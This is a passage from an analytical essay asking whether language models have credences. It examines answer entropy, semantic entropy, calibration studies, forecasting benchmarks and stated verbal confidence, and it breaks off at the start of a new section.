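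With enough information, we could work backwards from the output probabilities to the model's beliefs. At β = 0.5, the odds of A rose from 1.5 to 2.24. The natural logarithm of the ratio between these odds is 0.4, and multiplying by β gives a difference of 0.2 in expected reward. If exactly one of the two answers is right, their probabilities of being right must be 0.6 and 0.4. For a real model, we would have to know the reward and the pretrained probabilities, and training would have to have reached the optimum. We would also have to assume that the model has such beliefs, since a policy can have the right output probabilities without computing them from beliefs.

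Whether a model needs such a graded state depends on the reward. If only right answers earn reward and there is no KL penalty, the best policy needs to identify the likelier answer but not how much likelier it is. A model that registered only that A is likelier than B would earn as much as one that registered a probability of 0.6 for A. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, this training could give a model beliefs, but any information about their strength might be left over from pretraining, where it served to predict text. Scoring stated probabilities, or penalising wrong answers by different amounts, rewards the model for tracking how likely its answers are to be true.

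## Does a spread of answers mean the model is unsure?

If a model gives different answers when someone repeats a question, we might conclude that it is unsure. But its answers can also vary because several of them are right, because the question has more than one meaning, or because the question is about chance. The usual measure of spread is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads more evenly over more answers. In each of these hypothetical cases, a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, so the entropy is always log 2, or about 0.69.

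| Prompt | Answers | Cause of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Is digit 5,641 of π odd or even? | Odd, even | The model doesn't know |
| Name a prime number between 20 and 30 | 23, 29 | Both answers are right |
| When did *The Office* end? | 2003, 2013 | The British and American series ended in different years |
| Flip a fair coin | Heads, tails | The outcome is a matter of chance |

The 0.5 looks like a credence in the answer only in the π case. In the other cases, a model could divide its answers evenly even if it were certain that 23 and 29 are both prime and certain when each series ended.

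Researchers usually distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), more information can reduce the first but not the second, since nobody can improve on a forecast of 50% for a fair coin. These two terms don't separate all four causes. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) counts the existence of several right answers as aleatoric uncertainty. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) also counts ambiguity as aleatoric, although the user could remove the ambiguity by explaining what she meant.

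### Grouping answers by meaning

Different wordings of one answer also raise the entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to ignore such differences. They sample several answers and use a small language model to group them, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. They then add up the probabilities in each group and calculate the entropy of the totals:

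P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every answer s in group c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summed over the groups

In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The ordinary entropy is 0.94. Grouping the first two answers leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.33.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used semantic entropy to find wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They drew ten answers to each question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for predicting errors across 30 combinations of models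 and tasks, against 0.69 for ordinary entropy and 0.70 for P(True). The models, such as LLaMA 2, are now old, but the method needs only repeated answers, so researchers can use it with any model.

The grouping can fail in small ways. In one case it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", which made the model look unsure of a date it knew. A bigger problem is that 23 and 29 mean different things, so the semantic entropy of the prime question is still 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

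Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built a test to measure how much this matters. It has 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one that is too vague to answer. They tried many confidence measures on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and no measure was best throughout. When there was one right answer, the best measures combined token probabilities with agreement between samples. When there were several, measures based on token probabilities alone could do better, because disagreement between samples no longer suggested an error.

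Low semantic entropy doesn't show that a model knows the answer either, since the model may make the same mistake every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) looks for such mistakes by comparing different models. Among the 5% of answers that looked most certain by the usual measure, models disagreed significantly more about the wrong ones. A second model's disagreement is a good reason to doubt an answer, but it isn't evidence that the first model is unsure.

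### Why the spread alone can't settle it

Tomov and colleagues prove that no better formula for spread could solve the problem. Let p* be the correct distribution over answers and p the model's distribution. They divide the total uncertainty, measured by the cross-entropy of the two, into

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The first term is the aleatoric part, and the second, the KL divergence, is the epistemic part. For the π question, p* puts all the probability on the right answer, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is 0.69. For the prime question, if p* gives 23 and 29 a probability of 0.5 each, the aleatoric part is 0.69 and the epistemic part is 0. But p is the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only p can distinguish them. The proof covers any distribution over any number of answers.

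Using several models doesn't solve the problem. If half of them always answered 23 and half always answered 29, they would disagree as much as possible, yet the average of their probabilities would match p* exactly.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated p* for a set of questions from how often facts occur together in text. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 occurrences for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, giving probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. On questions like this, the existing methods measured epistemic uncertainty little better than guessing would.

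The proof is convincing, but this way of measuring ignorance is questionable. Suppose a model answers "heat" 98% of the time and gives each of the other two answers 1%. Its KL divergence from p* is about 1.9, so it counts as much more ignorant than a model that is evenly divided on the π question. Yet it may know that all three answers are right and prefer one. The question asks for one component, and nothing about fire makes 0.35 the correct probability of saying "heat". The KL divergence measures how well the model predicts what people write, which is a reasonable standard for a pretrained model but a poor one for an assistant.

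### Clarifying the question

Ambiguity is easier to isolate, because we can remove it and see what happens. One method has a language model write several clarifications of a question, such as "the British series" and "the American series", and then answer each clarified version. The reduction in entropy measures the ambiguity:

ambiguity = H(answers) − average H(answers after clarification)

For *The Office*, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0, so all of the entropy came from ambiguity. The π question needs no clarification, so its entropy stays at 0.69 and its measured ambiguity is 0. The prime question's measured ambiguity is also 0, so this method can't distinguish it from the π question.

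Nahum and colleagues object that the answers also depend on what the model has learned. If a model has learned only about the American series, it may answer 2013 to both clarified questions, and the measurement will not show the ambiguity. Conversely, two clarifications that mean the same thing may get different answers because their wording differs. They therefore skip the answers, group the clarifications by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups.

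On three sets of questions, this raised the average AUROC for detecting ambiguity from 0.61 to 0.63 and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens than methods that need answers. That is a large reduction in tokens, but 0.63 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even a perfect version would measure whether the question is ambiguous, not how confident the model is in an answer.

An ambiguous question may not make a model unsure. The models that Goloburda and colleagues tested nearly always chose one interpretation of a vague question and answered with apparent confidence, when they should have asked what the user meant. *MAQA* (2024) found that confidence measures lost less accuracy on ambiguous questions than on questions with several right answers, and said this was because most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer.

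### Predicting two answers

The proof by Tomov and colleagues applies to the probabilities of single answers. The probability of a pair of answers can contain more information. Suppose two experts independently answer the same question, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for each of them. If their answers are like separate draws from a known 60/40 distribution, the first tells us nothing about the second, and

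P(yes, yes) = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

If instead the answer is a fixed fact that both experts know and the model doesn't, hearing one "yes" makes the other certain:

P(yes, yes) = 0.6 × 1 = 0.60

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train models on pairs of independent answers to take advantage of this difference. The model first predicts one expert's answer, then sees it and predicts the other's. Like a student copying from a neighbour, it benefits from looking only if it doesn't already know what the experts would say. They measure this with

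V = P(y) × [P(y | y) − P(y)]

where P(y | y) is the probability that the second answer is y when the first was y. For "yes", V is 0 with independent draws and 0.24 with the unknown fact. They prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V is the average squared error in its probability for a single answer.

The method also works for uncertainty about a chance. A model might give heads a probability of 0.5 for a coin known to be fair, or for a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that does so 10% of the time. Two heads in a row have a probability of 0.25 for the fair coin, but (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 0.41, for the other coin. V is therefore 0 for the fair coin and 0.16 for the other. The square root of 0.16 is 0.4, which is how far the other coin's chance of heads is from 0.5.

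Running an ordinary model twice wouldn't give us the same information, because the runs are independent. A model that outputs "yes" 60% of the time will output it in both runs 36% of the time, whatever the reason for the spread.

Johnson and colleagues tested the idea by training a small transformer to make statements about the digits of π. The training answers were random true statements, such as "That's an even number" and "It is spelled S I X", which can both be true of one digit but have different meanings. To decide which of the model's statements to trust, they divided P(y) by P(y | y). This ratio is 1 if seeing the answer doesn't change its probability, and 0.6 for the unknown fact. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives an upper limit on the expected rate of false statements, and the observed rate was usually just below that limit. Selecting statements this way also left fewer false ones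 than grouping by meaning did. The ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model, and it occasionally reached 10,000 or more on malformed text.

The method requires two independent answers to each training question, which ordinary text rarely provides. It also measures how well the model predicts what the experts would say. In the knuckle-cracking example, a model could predict the mixture of replies perfectly, with V equal to 0, and still have no information about which reply is right.

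*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yadkori et al., 2024) proposes iterative prompting, which applies a similar idea to a model without training it on pairs. The researcher puts an earlier answer in the prompt and asks the question again. Suppose that seeing "odd" raises the probability of "odd" on the π question from 0.5 to 0.9. The pair "odd, odd" then has a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.25, which suggests that the model treated the first answer as information. But a model may also repeat an answer because it tends to follow the prompt, or avoid repeating one because it interprets the second request as a request for something new. After seeing 23, for example, it might well say 29. Training on independent pairs penalises these habits, but an ordinary model hasn't had that training.

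### Known chances

Games of chance offer a clearer test, because we know the correct probabilities. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die", along with versions that asked for a fair coin or a random choice. They ran each version five times per model, told the models to respond only with the result, and recorded the average probability of the chosen answer. These are some results for the versions that specified fairness or randomness.

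| Task | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Pick a card | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Every answer was a possible outcome, but both models said "heads" on all ten coin flips and "4" on all ten die rolls. Asking for randomness sometimes made the answers less random. It raised the probability of DeepSeek's chosen card, which was always the seven of hearts, from 0.6 to 0.99. In follow-up conversations, both models described the correct probabilities, though Toney-Wails and Wails give only examples of this.

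Some of the DeepSeek figures are hard to reconcile with its answers. Its average probability for the die roll was 0.3 without the word "fair" and 0.59 with it, and a model drawing from those probabilities would roll ten 4s in a row less than once in 5,000 attempts. The coin results don't have this problem.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran a larger test, mostly on GPT-4o, with 200 runs per task. When they told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A every time. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%, which proves little on its own because the prompt contained those numbers. But the model was also better at describing than at sampling the distribution of answers to real opinion surveys, which the prompt didn't supply. A single request for the whole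 distribution had about half the error of 100 answers from simulated respondents (0.22 against 0.46, where 0 is a perfect match).

Post-training seems to cause much of this. On five sampling tasks, pretrained versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models had average errors of about 0.2 on the same scale, while the post-trained versions had errors of 0.34 to 0.54. Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause, because the Mistral model was trained without it. The pretrained models weren't reliable either, and all of them failed the two tasks with five unequal options.

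None of this shows that the models have false beliefs about coins, because the frequency of an answer can differ from the credence behind it, as with Wagner and Abend's biased coin. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 in heads, but she may still say "heads" every time a friend asks her to call it. A model asked to flip a coin isn't even predicting anything, since there is no coin, and "heads" is as good a response as "tails". We can predict what the model will write from its probability of 0.999 for "heads", but we would have to ask it a different question to find out what it believes about coins.

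GPT-4o evidently used the stated probabilities to choose an answer, even though the frequency of its answers didn't match them. When Jang and colleagues swapped the 70% and 30%, it switched from always answering A to always answering B.

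## Does calibration show that a model has credences?

Suppose a model gives a confidence for thousands of answers about history, medicine and arithmetic, and in each subject about 70% of the answers given a confidence of 0.7 are right. Nobody programmed the model to give those particular answers 0.7. A natural explanation is that some state inside the model registers how likely each answer is to be right, on the same scale in every subject. Such a state would be a good candidate for a credence. This is an inference to the best explanation, like the one about spatial reasoning that Keeling and Street thought hasty. Its strength depends on what else could explain why the model's confidence matches its success rate.

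### Calibration in pretrained models

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. In 2022 they gave multiple-choice questions to pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and measured the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. The questions came from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection, and from tests of academic knowledge, logic, reading and common misconceptions. The largest models were well calibrated on all of these. Calibration usually improved with model size and when the prompt included example questions with answers.

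A model can choose among listed options just by comparing them with each other. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse. Asking whether a single proposed answer was true or false worked better. The largest model was well calibrated on this task too, although it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. It had more trouble judging answers it had written itself. Without examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability it gave to an answer being true, was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated, but 20 examples made it reasonably accurate.

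They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, and called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers, graded them, and trained the model to predict the share that were right, using an extra output added for this purpose. On new trivia questions the largest model's predictions were very well calibrated. The table gives its AUROC and Brier score on other tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks.

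| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 / 0.15 | 0.87 / 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 / 0.19 | 0.99 / 0.04 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 / 0.43 | 0.85 / 0.11 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 / 0.16 | 0.88 / 0.11 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 / 0.20 | 0.75 / 0.12 |

After training on trivia, the model generally gave higher probabilities to the arithmetic problems it would get right than to those it would get wrong, but the probabilities were badly calibrated. On the last-word task, it gave nearly every question a low probability. The argument for credences requires a given probability to mean the same thing in every subject, but in these tests calibration transferred less well than the ability to separate easy questions from hard ones.

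P(IK) responded sensibly to information in the prompt. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained P(IK) only on questions without articles. On maths problems, helpful hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it.

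A low P(IK), the probability a model assigns to knowing the answer, might mean only that a question is hard for everyone. To check this, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" compared two models of the same size and design trained on different text. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.41 on questions that only B answered correctly. Model B's averages were 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. So the predictions contained some information about the particular model, but not much.

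### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who can't tell true statements from false ones can still be perfectly calibrated by giving 50% to every statement in a test where half are true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts the annual average chance of rain every day. Kadavath and colleagues' models did more than this, since their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones.

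Researchers can also produce calibration from outside the model. Take any score s and replace it with

g(s) = the share of answers with score s that are right

Suppose 70% of a model's one-line answers are right and 40% of its longer answers are. If we assign 0.7 to the short answers and 0.4 to the long ones, these numbers are calibrated by construction. They are even slightly higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones, but nobody would say that the length of an answer is the model's credence in it.

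Forecasting systems use corrections of this kind. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the news and averages ten forecasts from a language model. Its forecasts stayed too close to the middle of the scale, so its developers replaced each forecast p with

p′ = σ(√3 × log(p/(1 − p)))

This formula turns 0.7 into 0.81 and 0.3 into 0.19. It improved the Brier score on one set of questions from 0.114 to 0.108, but when *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied it to forecasts from another group of models, the score worsened from 0.152 to 0.154. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) also found that several standard corrections fitted to past data made calibration worse on 3,208 questions from a prediction market that had not supplied any of that data. If a correction has to change with the questions, the model's own numbers lack the constant scale that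 the argument tries to explain.

### Calibration from log loss

Pretraining itself provides another explanation. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* considers a simple way to adjust a model: multiply the probabilities of all the likelier texts by s, then rescale everything so that the total is 1. Suppose the model gives these texts a total probability of q, but they actually make up a share a of the data. Up to a constant, the average loss is

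L(s) = −a log s + log(1 − q + qs)

and its slope at s = 1 is q − a. If q is 0.8 and a is 0.7, the slope is 0.1, so making s slightly smaller lowers the loss. The model can't be at a minimum until q equals a, which is a form of calibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove a more general result of this kind for classifiers, without assuming that they are anywhere near the best possible.

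Very simple models can therefore be calibrated. Kalai and Vempala point to old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. If "rain" followed a certain pair of words 30% of the time in the training text, the model gives it a probability of 0.3 after that pair. Such a model is calibrated word by word, but it writes mostly gibberish, and we are not tempted to say it has beliefs about the weather.

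Kalai and Vempala also show that calibration to text differs from calibration to truth. Their example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should give some probability to many such posts, most of which would be false if it wrote them itself. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model must invent facts of this kind at a rate of at least roughly

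(facts that appear exactly once in the training data) / (all training examples)

If half the posts about people's lunches state a fact that appears only once, about half the lunches the model describes will be made up. The probability of writing the post about Alexa Wilkins may be an excellent estimate of how often such a post occurs, but it isn't the model's confidence that she had the sandwich.

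Log loss favours calibrated confidence in an answer only when the next piece of text is likely to be the right answer, as in a quiz with an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that even then, calibration requires the model to predict, before it answers, how likely it is to give each answer. To test this, they trained small add-ons to pretrained models to predict the distribution of a model's answers from a maths question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. Pretrained models were poorly calibrated on maths problems when they reasoned step by step, which makes the final answer hard to predict. On school maths problems, the most common answer they reached this way was almost always right, but often only a weak plurality of the samples gave it.

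This is good evidence that log loss produces the calibration. It doesn't rule out credences, because an explanation of why training favours calibration leaves open how the model achieves it. The model might do so by registering how likely each answer is to be true. But Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation only requires the model to have information about what it will write, which it could have without separately estimating whether the answer is true. Small pretrained models were about as well calibrated as large ones, so calibration doesn't seem to require a sophisticated model.

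### Credences without calibration

People can have credences even if they are badly calibrated, since otherwise nobody could be overconfident. Suppose a commuter is 90% sure each morning that she will reach the office by nine, but is late one day in three. Her confidence is too high, but it still explains why she schedules meetings for nine.

A recent study of mathematical ability also found poor calibration combined with useful confidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. In August 2026, the model stated a probability for each conjecture and then tried to settle them. Of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, it settled 9 (10%), with proofs that passed a computer proof checker. Its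 stated probabilities averaged 62%, which implies about 54 successes. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

The model's probabilities still helped to identify the conjectures it could settle, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, several of them on closely linked problems. Khaitan and colleagues report that high probabilities often went to conjectures with a structure the model could exploit, but that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a full proof. A mathematician who made this mistake would be overconfident, but we wouldn't conclude that she had no degrees of confidence. But a ranking is weaker evidence of credences than a calibrated scale, since a model could produce a ranking by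 sorting problems into promising and unpromising.

### Forecasts of later events

Many calibration tests use facts that a model could have memorised. Questions about events after its training are harder to answer from memory, so the model has to estimate how likely an event is from the information it has.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Nel gave five models 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025, without letting them search for news. Each model answered yes or no and then stated its confidence that the answer was "yes". Nel reports calibration errors from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2.

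The higher figure is probably wrong. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but stated a confidence below 50% only once, so it must nearly always have given its confidence in its own answer rather than in "yes". Three of the other models seem to have done this some of the time. The following figures are safer because they use the confidence in whichever answer the stated number implies is more likely, which is nearly the same whether the model gave its confidence in "yes" or in its own answer.

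| Model | Average confidence | Right answers | Wrong when above 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 69% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 64% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79% | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 65% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% | 66% | 32% |

All five models were overconfident, by about 5 to 16 percentage points on average and by more at the highest confidence levels. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, slightly better than the 0.24 it would have scored by giving every event the overall rate of 40%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026) reported a similar result for six models answering prediction-market questions, also without searches, where the strongest did barely better than the overall rate.

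Not all later results show overconfidence. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions about future science, but that every model it tested was overconfident on yes-or-no questions and dates. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (November 2026), models forecast whether large cancer trials would be completed. Their average forecasts were too low, at 66% to 71%, when 75% of the trials were completed. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini still had Brier scores of 0.10 to 0.13, better than the 0.19 from always forecasting the overall completion rate. DeepSeek stated exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials and scored 0.22.

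Some models are also too cautious on questions about the present and past. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, though it tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident and scored 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 expected from guessing at 25% confidence.

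One type of question was about things the model had no way to know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models stated 25% confidence, as if guessing among four options, but were right far more often than that. Their stated confidence apparently left out some information they had about which option was likelier. The 25% may have expressed a judgement that the question was unanswerable rather than a degree of belief in the chosen answer.

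Systems that can search for news do much better. *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.100 with searches and 0.361 without them on 64 prediction markets that closed in August 2025, while market prices scored 0.111. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

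These results show that models can turn evidence into good probabilities about events they couldn't have memorised, and a constant guess can't explain this success. But the probability often comes from a whole system rather than a single run of a model. *AIA Forecaster* averages ten runs, lets another model resolve disagreements, and rescales the result. If one run gave 0.5 and another gave 0.9, the average would be 0.7, which may be the best forecast although neither run gave it. Most of the leading systems on such tests are specialised, though Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind.

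A model can also make a good final forecast without weighing each piece of evidence properly. Suppose a news report is twice as likely to appear if an event is going to happen as if it isn't. Someone with a credence of 0.5 who reads the report should move to 0.67. A model that moved only to 0.55 would be updating too little. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (August 2026) cites evidence that models update inconsistently and too cautiously on news from after their training. Calibration tests on a fixed set of questions can miss these errors.

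### What calibration is evidence of

If a signal is calibrated without outside correction, separates right answers from wrong ones, and keeps doing both on unfamiliar subjects, the model must contain information about how likely its answers are to be right. This would largely meet Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion. It wouldn't show that the model uses the information, or that its probabilities are consistent with one another. It also wouldn't identify the state that carries the information, which a mentalist would want to know before calling anything a credence.

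Calibration matters most on Lewis's account. His interpreter has to find the credences that make the best sense of the whole system, and the principle of charity requires her to prefer credences that someone with the same evidence could reasonably have. The numbers from a calibrated signal fit this description without much adjustment. She could still attribute credences to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, despite its poor calibration on the conjectures, if she could explain its mistakes. But if a model's numbers had nothing to do with its success on any subject, she would have little reason to treat them as credences.

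On Ramsey's account, credences are whatever guides choices, so calibration is almost irrelevant, because a model could state perfectly calibrated probabilities without acting on them. If Lennertz is right that credences are thoughts about probability, calibration shows that a model's stated probabilities are good estimates, but not that the model believes them, since it might only be imitating a careful speaker.

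Hofweber and colleagues deny that purely pretrained models have beliefs. If they are right, the models that Kadavath and colleagues found to be well calibrated in 2022 had no credences, whereas a post-trained model with worse calibration might have them.

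## Is stated confidence a report of a credence?

We usually find out how sure someone is by asking her. A model that states 95% confidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia likewise seems to be reporting a credence of 0.95. One reason to doubt that it is reporting a credence is that the program draws the figure at random from several that the model might have given. Another is that the model learned to write such figures from text in which people described their own confidence.

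### One credence, many reports

Keeling and Street object that even if a model has a credence, chance determines whether the number it writes matches that credence. Suppose a model asked about Canberra gives "95%" a probability of 0.6, "90%" 0.3 and "80%" 0.1. It will write "80%" in about one run in ten, although nothing about the model has changed.

People's reports vary too. Someone who is fairly sure she locked the door might say 90% now and 85% an hour later without having changed her mind. Keeling and Street accept this, and think that if nearly all of 100 runs gave figures from 93% to 97%, we could plausibly infer that the model was about 95% sure. Their objection rules out treating a single figure as exact, but we can still use reports as evidence. In the Canberra example, a researcher could skip the repeated runs and calculate the average report, 92%, from the probabilities.

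Averaging repeated reports removes random error but not a constant bias. Keeling and Street also point out that we lack an account of what would make a model's reports follow its credence. Reports can disagree even without sampling. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had Google's Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in the same answers under two different prompts, always taking the most probable token. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63, so one accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the other. In a small test on 100 trivia questions, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that switching between equivalent prompts about the same answers changed stated confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average.

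### Words for probabilities

Models often express confidence in words such as "likely", so reporting any credence would also require matching it to a word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* compares the numbers that 19 models attach to 11 phrases with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the phrases as people do and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they gave higher numbers for most of the others. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Someone who reads a model's "unlikely" as people usually mean it will therefore tend to underestimate the probability that the model attaches to it.

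The table gives some models' average errors when they translated a number into a phrase and the phrase back into a number. A model that always translated back to 50 would have an average error of about 25.

| Model | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |

About 1.7 points of GPT-5.5's error were unavoidable because it used only 15 different numbers. Four models did worse than always answering 50, and Mistral-7B's results were statistically indistinguishable from chance. A phrase from one of the best models is therefore nearly as informative as a number, but those from some small models may carry almost no information.

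Even a consistent mapping from phrases to numbers might not be enough to recover a credence. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites Belem and colleagues, who found that models give the same phrase a higher number when it accompanies a statement they treat as true than when it accompanies one they don't.

### Imitating a calibrated speaker

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) warn in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a calibrated model might only be imitating a calibrated person. A model that learns to mimic human language will learn to write "I'm 95% sure" whether or not it has any credences.

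A model that simply copied human confidence wouldn't usually be calibrated, because a person's confidence fits what that person knows rather than what the model knows. Lin and colleagues note that GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse at questions such as 2 × 3 × 7. If it had copied human confidence, it would have been far too sure of its arithmetic.

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" used arithmetic to test whether GPT-3 could learn to state its own confidence. The training data were GPT-3's answers to about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each labelled with the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right. After this training, GPT-3 stated its confidence on two sets of new questions. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its Brier score was 0.220 (lower is better). Always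 stating the single confidence that best fit the training questions would have scored 0.341. On multiplication and division, GPT-3 did no better than this constant (0.155 against 0.153).

The comparison on questions with several right answers makes GPT-3 look better than it should. Its median accuracy was 65% on those questions but only 21% on the training questions, so a constant confidence level suited to the training questions was bound to do badly. GPT-3 did raise its confidence on the easier questions, but not by enough.

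Lin and colleagues think a model with good calibration on diverse questions is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence. Their experiment makes it unlikely that GPT-3 was copying people. But the training labels described types of question rather than individual answers, so even 10 × 10 = 100 could be given a low confidence label. GPT-3 might have learned which types of question it tends to get wrong, as a teacher learns which types a pupil gets wrong, without any state that registers how sure it is of a particular answer. Reinforcement learning that rewards calibrated statements doesn't rule this out either.

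Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for signs of imitation in the training data. For each question, they retrieved training texts similar to the question and answer, and others similar to the request for a confidence figure, then estimated how much each text had influenced the model's stated confidence. In OLMo 2 13B, texts about the subject had the greater influence in fewer pairwise comparisons than texts about confidence did (a ratio of 0.78), but in OLMo 2 7B they had the greater influence in more (1.42). They suggest that models may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

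This is weak evidence of imitation. Leaving the stated figure out of the calculation barely changed the ratios (to 0.75 and 1.41), so we can learn little from the method about why a model wrote 95% rather than 60%. A model also has to learn somewhere what "confidence" means, and texts that use the word are an obvious place.

A model might also imitate a careful speaker who knew what it knows, by working out how confident that speaker would be and writing that. This subtler kind of imitation is harder to rule out, but it would require the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, and that estimate might itself be a credence.

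### When a model computes its confidence

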